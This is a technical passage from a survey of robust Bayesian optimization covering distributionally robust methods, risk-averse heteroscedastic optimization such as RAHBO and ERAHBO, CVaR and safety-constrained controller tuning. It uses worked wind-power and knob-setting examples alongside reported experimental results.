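StableOpt was too conservative to do well on either revenue or robust regret. The GP-UCB variant ignored the shift between the 48-hour window and the next hour, and its robust regret grew linearly. The new method had almost no robust regret, but this was nearly guaranteed, since solving its objective exactly gives zero robust regret. Revenue on recorded data is a more demanding test, but in its conclusion the paper claims an improvement only in robust regret.

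StableOpt's result also depends on its list of contexts. The authors included every context within one radius of the forecast mean, using a distance between distributions as if it were a distance between wind outputs. They note there is no canonical choice, and a different list could have made StableOpt more or less cautious.

### Too many contexts

The convex problem has one variable for each context, and the algorithm solves it for every input on every trial. Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to fairly small, finite sets of contexts. Users have to divide a continuous quantity such as temperature into a coarse grid.

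Other distances make the calculation easier. Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Quadrature Optimization*, worked on a related problem at the same time, with a fixed sample of contexts that the learner can query at will. They used the chi-squared divergence, which adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability. Husain, Nguyen and van den Hengel (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with φ-divergences*, extended the approach to a family of distances that includes this one. They replaced the search for a worst distribution with a single maximization over the input and two extra numbers. For a chi-squared set of small enough radius ε, the lowest average is simply

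average − √(ε × variance),

where the variance is that of the reward across contexts, a quantity that also serves as a measure of risk in its own right. In the wind example, a promise of 10 has an average of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 10.8, against 4.54 and 0.18 for a promise of 4. The two scores are equal when ε is 0.031, which corresponds to a calm probability of 0.153, the same switching point as before.

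Husain and colleagues report that their method was five times faster than the 2020 method on a five-dimensional problem and ten times faster on a six-dimensional one. They found no official code for the older algorithm, so they wrote their own version. One drawback of their approach is that a chi-squared set includes only distributions over contexts that appear in the reference. If the past 48 hours were all windy, every distribution in the set gives a calm hour zero probability, however large the set's radius.

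*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context* (Micheli, Balta and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the grid and this restriction. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. For example, moving 0.05 of the probability from an output of 10 to an output of 4 gives a distance of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, in the same units as the wind output. The algorithm takes the average upper bound under the reference distribution and subtracts the radius times the steepest slope of that bound with respect to the context.

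In the wind example, each unit by which output falls short of a promise of 10 reduces the payoff by 6. A radius of 0.3 therefore lowers the average from 6.4 to 6.4 − 0.3 × 6 = 4.6, which matches the table's value for a calm probability of 0.15. In general, the slope gives only an upper limit on the loss, so the score may be too pessimistic.

The Wasserstein method took 44.3 seconds for 100 trials on the Ackley test function, while the 2020 method took 644.9 seconds. On the Branin function, the times were 54.5 and 131.6 seconds, respectively. Both methods ran on the same processor, but the times also depend on grid size. The 2020 method's regret was also not competitive, which Micheli and colleagues attribute to the coarse grid it needed to run in reasonable time.

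### Choosing the radius, or a target instead

Even with a faster calculation, the user still has to choose the radius. If it is too small, the true distribution may fall outside the set, in which case the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too large, the user gives up reward to protect against conditions that will not occur.

Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, replace the radius with a target value. For each input they calculate its fragility, the smallest number k such that, under every possible distribution,

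average reward ≥ target − k × (distance from the reference distribution).

Their algorithm estimates fragility from the upper confidence bounds and tries the input with the lowest estimate. In the wind example, with a target of 4.5 and the same kernel as before, fragility is about 0.6 for a promise of 4 and about 38 for a promise of 10. If the target is 6, a promise of 4 becomes unacceptable because it earns only 4.54 even when the forecast is right. So the target also determines how cautious the choice is, but an operator may find it easier to name an acceptable income than a distance between distributions.

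Saday and colleagues ran the 2020 method with a radius equal to the true shift, a third of it, and three times it. On their synthetic function, the method found the one solution that reached the target only when the radius was exact. They also tested both methods on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the input is an insulin dose and the context is the amount of carbohydrate in a meal, which patients often misjudge. The target was a blood glucose level within 10 mg/dl of 112.5. The 2020 method could do better when it was given the exact size of the shift on each trial, but the new method did better when the radius was too small or too large.

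No method can guarantee the target under an arbitrary shift. The bound on the total shortfall below the target still contains the sum of the shifts, as in the 2020 theorem, although the user no longer has to supply them. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) applies the same idea to StableOpt's problem, where the chosen input may be perturbed. One of its two algorithms looks for the input that can be perturbed furthest before its value drops below the target.

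### Which optimum to compare with

A choice can have zero robust regret and still earn less than another choice would under the true distribution. Suppose the uncertainty set allows a calm probability of up to 0.3 but the true probability is 0.1. A promise of 4 then has no robust regret, yet it earns 1.86 less per hour than a promise of 10. Micheli and colleagues compare each choice with the best input under the true distribution. By this measure, too, their general bound includes a term that grows with the sum of the radii. When the learner estimates a fixed distribution from past contexts, the bound falls to about √T for the squared exponential kernel.

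Robust methods do not always do better on this stricter measure. In the same paper, the algorithm with its radius set to zero did very well when the learner could estimate a fixed distribution from data. The robust version had lower regret in another example, where the reference distribution stayed wrong.

In *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation*, Ramazyan and Derkach (2026) compared nine methods on nine problems, again measuring regret against the true optimum. The zero-radius method had an average rank of 2.6, the 2020 method 6.8 and StableOpt 8.9. Even GP-UCB, which ignores the context, ranked ahead of the 2020 method at 4.8. Their own method, which combines four kernels, came first at 2.0, but its lead over the zero-radius method was not statistically significant. Its score adds a bonus where the kernels disagree, which encourages exploration, so its success is not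 evidence that caution improves performance.

These rankings come from problems in which each new context is drawn from the same distribution as the old ones, so the forecast improves with every trial. They are good evidence against using a wide uncertainty set under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about cases where the forecast stays wrong, which the general 2020 method was designed to handle.

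## Optimizing when some choices give more variable results

Even when no one has tampered with the readings and the forecast is accurate, a machine can give a different result each time it runs at the same setting. Most Bayesian optimization methods assume that this random variation is equally large at every setting. When its size depends on the input, it is called heteroscedastic noise. *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization* (Makarova, Usmanova, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) presents an algorithm for this case called RAHBO, which looks for an input with a high average result and low variance when both are unknown at the start.

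### Why GP-UCB returns to noisy settings

GP-UCB's goal ignores variance, but the algorithm tends to sample the noisier of two equally good settings more often. Suppose two knob positions have the same predicted mean, and the model has the correct noise variance v for each. With a prior variance of 1, the model's variance after n readings at a position is v/(n + v). After ten readings at each position, the standard deviation is 0.53 where v is 4 and 0.16 where v is 0.25. The noisy position therefore has the higher upper bound, and GP-UCB tries it again. The two upper bounds become equal only when the noisy position has had 16 times as many readings as the steady one.

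### The mean-variance objective

RAHBO replaces the mean with a score that also counts variance:

score = mean − alpha × variance.

The user chooses alpha, which must be zero or more, before the search begins. Suppose position A has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, while position B has a mean of 9.5 and a variance of 0.25. At alpha = 0, the score is the mean, so A wins. At alpha = 0.5, A scores 10 − 2 = 8 and B scores 9.5 − 0.125 = 9.375. B wins once alpha exceeds about 0.13, because the penalty for A's extra variance then outweighs its half-unit advantage in the mean.

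### How RAHBO works

Variance can't be estimated from a single reading, so RAHBO measures each chosen input k times. For example, the five readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a sample mean of 10. Their squared distances from that mean add up to 10, and dividing by k − 1 = 4 gives a sample variance of 2.5.

RAHBO fits one Gaussian process to the sample means and another to the sample variances. The model of the means needs the noise variance at each input. Because this is unknown, RAHBO uses its upper confidence bound, capped at a known maximum, and divides by k because an average of k readings has 1/k the variance of a single reading. If the bound overstates the noise, the confidence bounds on the mean become wider but remain valid.

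The next input is the one with the highest optimistic score, which combines the upper bound on the mean with the lower bound on the variance. At the end, RAHBO reports the tried input with the highest pessimistic score, using the lower bound on the mean and the upper bound on the variance. Partway through a search with alpha = 0.5, the bounds might look like this:

| Position | Bounds on the mean | Bounds on the variance | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
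|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 to 11 | 2 to 6 | 10.00 | 6.00 |
| B | 9 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 9.95 | 8.75 |

RAHBO would measure A next, because A might still turn out to be better. If the search had to stop now, RAHBO would report B.

### The guarantee and the number of repeats

Regret now compares scores instead of means, and it counts all k measurements in each round. Makarova and colleagues proved that, with high probability, and leaving out constants and factors that depend on the noise level,

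regret after T rounds ≤ k × √T × (beta × √gamma + alpha × beta' × √gamma').

Here gamma and gamma' are the information gains for the mean and the variance, and beta and beta' are the multipliers in their confidence bounds. For the squared exponential kernel, the regret is sublinear. The number of rounds needed to report an input whose score is within ε of the best grows roughly as 1/ε².

The proof assumes that the variance, like the mean, is a smooth function with a bounded norm. The noise must average zero, be independent from one round to the next and have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with the same variance. The errors in the sample variances must also have thin tails. Gaussian noise fails this last condition because its sample variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, whose upper tail is too heavy. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover Gaussian noise, which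 is the most common noise model and the one used in the paper's first experiment. Uniform noise avoids the problem because it is bounded.

Increasing k, the number of repeats, makes the variance estimates more accurate but increases the leading factor in the bound. With a total of N measurements there are N/k rounds, and k × √(N/k) equals √(k × N), so quadrupling k doubles that factor. For Gaussian noise with a true variance of 4, the standard deviation of the sample variance is 5.7 with two readings, 1.9 with ten and 1.3 with twenty. The user has to fix k in advance, and the theorem does not identify the best value.

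### Tests on simulated functions, a laser model and fraud data

In all four experiments, Krause and his coauthors set the confidence multiplier to 2 instead of its theoretical value. They compared RAHBO with a version of GP-UCB that allows for heteroscedastic noise. They also tried a two-stage method that learns the variance across the whole range before it starts to optimize.

The first test used a sine function with two equally high peaks, one in a low-noise region and one in a high-noise region. Each of the 30 runs had 60 rounds of ten readings. GP-UCB concentrated on the high-noise peak, while RAHBO concentrated on the low-noise one. The inputs RAHBO reported did well on both the mean alone and the combined score.

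The Branin function, a standard test problem, has three equally high peaks. The authors gave the peaks different noise levels. Over 25 runs of 150 rounds, again with ten readings each, GP-UCB sampled the noisiest peak most often. RAHBO favoured the quieter peaks and had lower regret.

For the Swiss free-electron laser, the authors trained a neural network on real measurements from an earlier study and used it to simulate the pulse energy, rather than tuning the laser itself. Each of the 15 runs started with 30 points and then adjusted the four most sensitive parameters over 200 rounds. RAHBO greatly reduced the variance but slightly lowered the mean pulse energy, while GP-UCB ran more trials at noisy settings and sometimes missed the highest mean as well. The authors estimated the noise from the network's squared prediction errors, so some of the simulated noise may come from errors in the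 network.

The laser simulation also showed that the pessimistic reporting rule is useful. When each method instead reported the setting with its best observed value, they all did about equally well, because noisy settings produce the most lucky readings.

The last test tuned a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to detect credit card fraud. The data covered 285,000 transactions over two days, 0.2% of them fraudulent. The authors trained the classifier on the first half and tested it on five consecutive later periods, which served as the k = 5 repeats. After 50 rounds in each of 15 runs, RAHBO and GP-UCB had similar average errors, but RAHBO's results varied less between periods. Every candidate faced the same five periods, so this variation reflects changes over time more than independent noise. The result is useful evidence about uneven performance, but the test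 does not match the setting the theorem describes.

### When variance is the wrong penalty

These experiments show that RAHBO can optimize its score, but not that the score matches what a user wants. The score penalizes variation above the mean as well as below it. An even chance of 0 or 10 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so at alpha = 0.5 it scores 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. A certain 0 gets a higher score of 0, even though the gamble never does worse and does much better half the time. RAHBO's assumptions about the noise allow this example. The problem doesn't arise when every outcome is Gaussian, because a more variable Gaussian always has some chance of a worse result.

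The choice also depends on the units. At alpha = 0.1, position A scores 9.6 and position B 9.475, so A is preferred. If the engineer records the same outcomes in units one tenth as large, the means become 100 and 95 and the variances 400 and 25. A then scores 60 and B 92.5, so B is preferred even though the machine hasn't changed. Dividing alpha by ten would restore the original choice.

Penalizing the standard deviation solves the units problem because it scales the same way as the mean. Iwazaki, Inatsu and Takeuchi (2020), in *Mean-Variance Analysis in Bayesian Optimization under Uncertainty*, maximize a weighted sum of the mean and the negative standard deviation. For users who cannot set the weight in advance, they also search for the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Another version optimizes one measure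 subject to a limit on the other. In their problem, the variation comes from a condition whose probability distribution is known and whose value the learner observes after each trial. RAHBO does not need this observation.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk averages only the worst results, such as the worst 10% at the 10% level. Changing the units does not affect which option scores best, and a certain 0 never scores higher than the gamble between 0 and 10.

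It also distinguishes between settings that have the same mean and variance. Suppose a setting returns 10 in 99% of runs and −10 in the rest, so its mean is 9.8 and its variance is 3.96. A setting with Gaussian results and the same mean and variance gets the same mean-variance score for every alpha, but the worst 1% of results average −10 for the first setting and about 4.5 for the second. RAHBO may not detect the failures, because ten readings would include none of them about 90% of the time, giving a sample variance of zero.

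In *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters*, Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues (2026) optimize conditional value-at-risk when the right kernel is unknown. A kernel that is too smooth can fit most of the data well and still miss a narrow range of conditions in which failures occur. Their algorithm starts with a list of candidate models and discards those that conflict with the data. It chooses trials using both the uncertainty within the remaining models and the disagreement between them. It then recommends one of the inputs it has tried, judging each by the worst estimate from any remaining model. If the list contains a correct model, regret is sublinear for sufficiently smooth kernels, although the bound grows in proportion to the length of the list.

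One test used a simulated chemical reactor that can overheat. The algorithm chose the reaction rate, concentration and cooling, while impurities, degraded cooling and the starting temperature varied from run to run. The cheapest recipes were also the most likely to exceed the temperature limit, which carried a large penalty. The candidate models came from smaller reactors, which cool more easily, so the models underestimated the danger. Over ten runs, the new method finished with lower regret than the alternatives. On a robot-pushing task, a competing method that learned its model from scratch did better than the new method.

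Margraf and colleagues assume that the engineer can set the disturbances during trials and knows how likely each one is to occur in actual use, so their method cannot simply replace RAHBO when the source of the variation is unknown or impossible to control.

### Repeating only where it helps

RAHBO repeats every setting a fixed number of times, k, which takes a lot of computation when each measurement is a full training run. In reinforcement learning, two runs with identical settings can produce very different results because the starting point and the exploration are random. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (Che, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) introduced ERAHBO, which keeps RAHBO's two models but determines during the search how often to repeat each setting.

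ERAHBO runs each new setting at least twice and at most 20 times. It stops early once the setting's optimistic score is no higher than the best pessimistic score among the settings already tried. In the table of positions A and B, it would stop measuring A once A's optimistic score fell to 8.75. Clearly worse settings need few runs, but halving the gap between two scores roughly quadruples the number needed.

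Che and colleagues tested the method on 19 reinforcement-learning tasks. For each task, they trained each of 512 configurations 50 times and stored the results so that every optimizer could use the same data. ERAHBO beat both RAHBO with two repeats and RAHBO with 20 repeats on seven tasks, and beat at least one of them on 16. Its average rank among the four methods was 1.79, compared with 2.37 for RAHBO with two repeats, 2.42 for RAHBO with 20 and 3.42 for GP-UCB. Its lead over RAHBO with two repeats was not statistically significant.

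The two-repeat version was also faster at first. On the 11 tasks where every method cut its regret to a quarter of the starting level, it needed an average of 148 training runs to do so, compared with 194 for ERAHBO and 305 for RAHBO with 20 repeats. Its final results were less consistent, often either the best or the worst of the four. ERAHBO did poorly on several grid-world tasks from the XLand collection, where few configurations worked well. Without a good configuration to compare against, it could not reject poor ones early and used many runs on them.

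The authors removed configurations that returned invalid results, including 182 of the 512 in one task, so the rankings leave out a kind of failure that matters for reliable training. The regret bound allows the number of repeats to vary between fixed limits, but it does not fully account for using the results to decide when to stop repeating. ERAHBO also keeps the mean-variance score, which Che and colleagues acknowledge depends on scale and does not directly target rare failures.

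### Adding a safety constraint

A high enough mean can always outweigh a variance penalty. At alpha = 0.5, a setting with a variance of 100 beats one with no variance if its mean is more than 50 higher. A controller can also be dangerous without any variance, for example if it makes a machine vibrate violently on every run. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to handle safety limits separate from performance, so that good performance cannot compensate for breaking one.

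*Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (König, Ozols, Makarova, Krause and colleagues, 2023) combines such a limit with RAHBO. Its algorithm, RAGoOSE, adds a third Gaussian process for a safety measure and tries only settings whose upper confidence bound on that measure is within the limit. If the most promising setting is not yet known to be safe, the algorithm tests a safe one near the edge of the region known to be safe, to find out whether it can move toward the promising one. Unlike RAHBO's variance penalty, this limit applies to every trial.

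They first tested RAGoOSE on a function with three equally good optima: one unsafe, one noisy, and one safe with little noise. Over 30 runs, 0.03% of RAGoOSE's trials gave readings above the safety limit, compared with 0.07% for the same kind of safe search without risk aversion and 7.90% for a method that only favours settings likely to be safe. RAGoOSE's final settings also had the lowest noise variance.

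König and colleagues then tuned four controller parameters on a real positioning machine of a type used in semiconductor manufacturing. They compared runs with alpha at 0 and at 100 against the machine's built-in tuning routine. Lower error is better here, so they add the variance penalty to the error.

| Tuning method | Average position error (nm) | Variance (nm²) | Error + 100 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
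| RAGoOSE, alpha = 0 | 2.46 | 0.0092 | 3.38 |
| RAGoOSE, alpha = 100 | 2.54 | 0.0083 | 3.38 |
| Built-in routine | 4.99 | 0.0058 | 5.57 |

Neither RAGoOSE run broke the safety limit, and both roughly halved the error of the built-in routine, although that routine had the lowest variance. Risk aversion made almost no difference to the final result, because the most accurate settings on this machine were also among those with lower variance. With alpha at 100, however, the algorithm avoided high-variance settings during the search. Estimating the variance took ten times as many measurements, and each round lasted 32 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for an earlier safe method.

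RAGoOSE models variable noise in performance but assumes constant noise in the safety measure. Its safety constraint, like SafeOpt's, applies only to the average, so individual runs can still exceed the limit, most often where the safety measure varies widely. The RAGoOSE paper proposes modeling variance in the safety measurements next.
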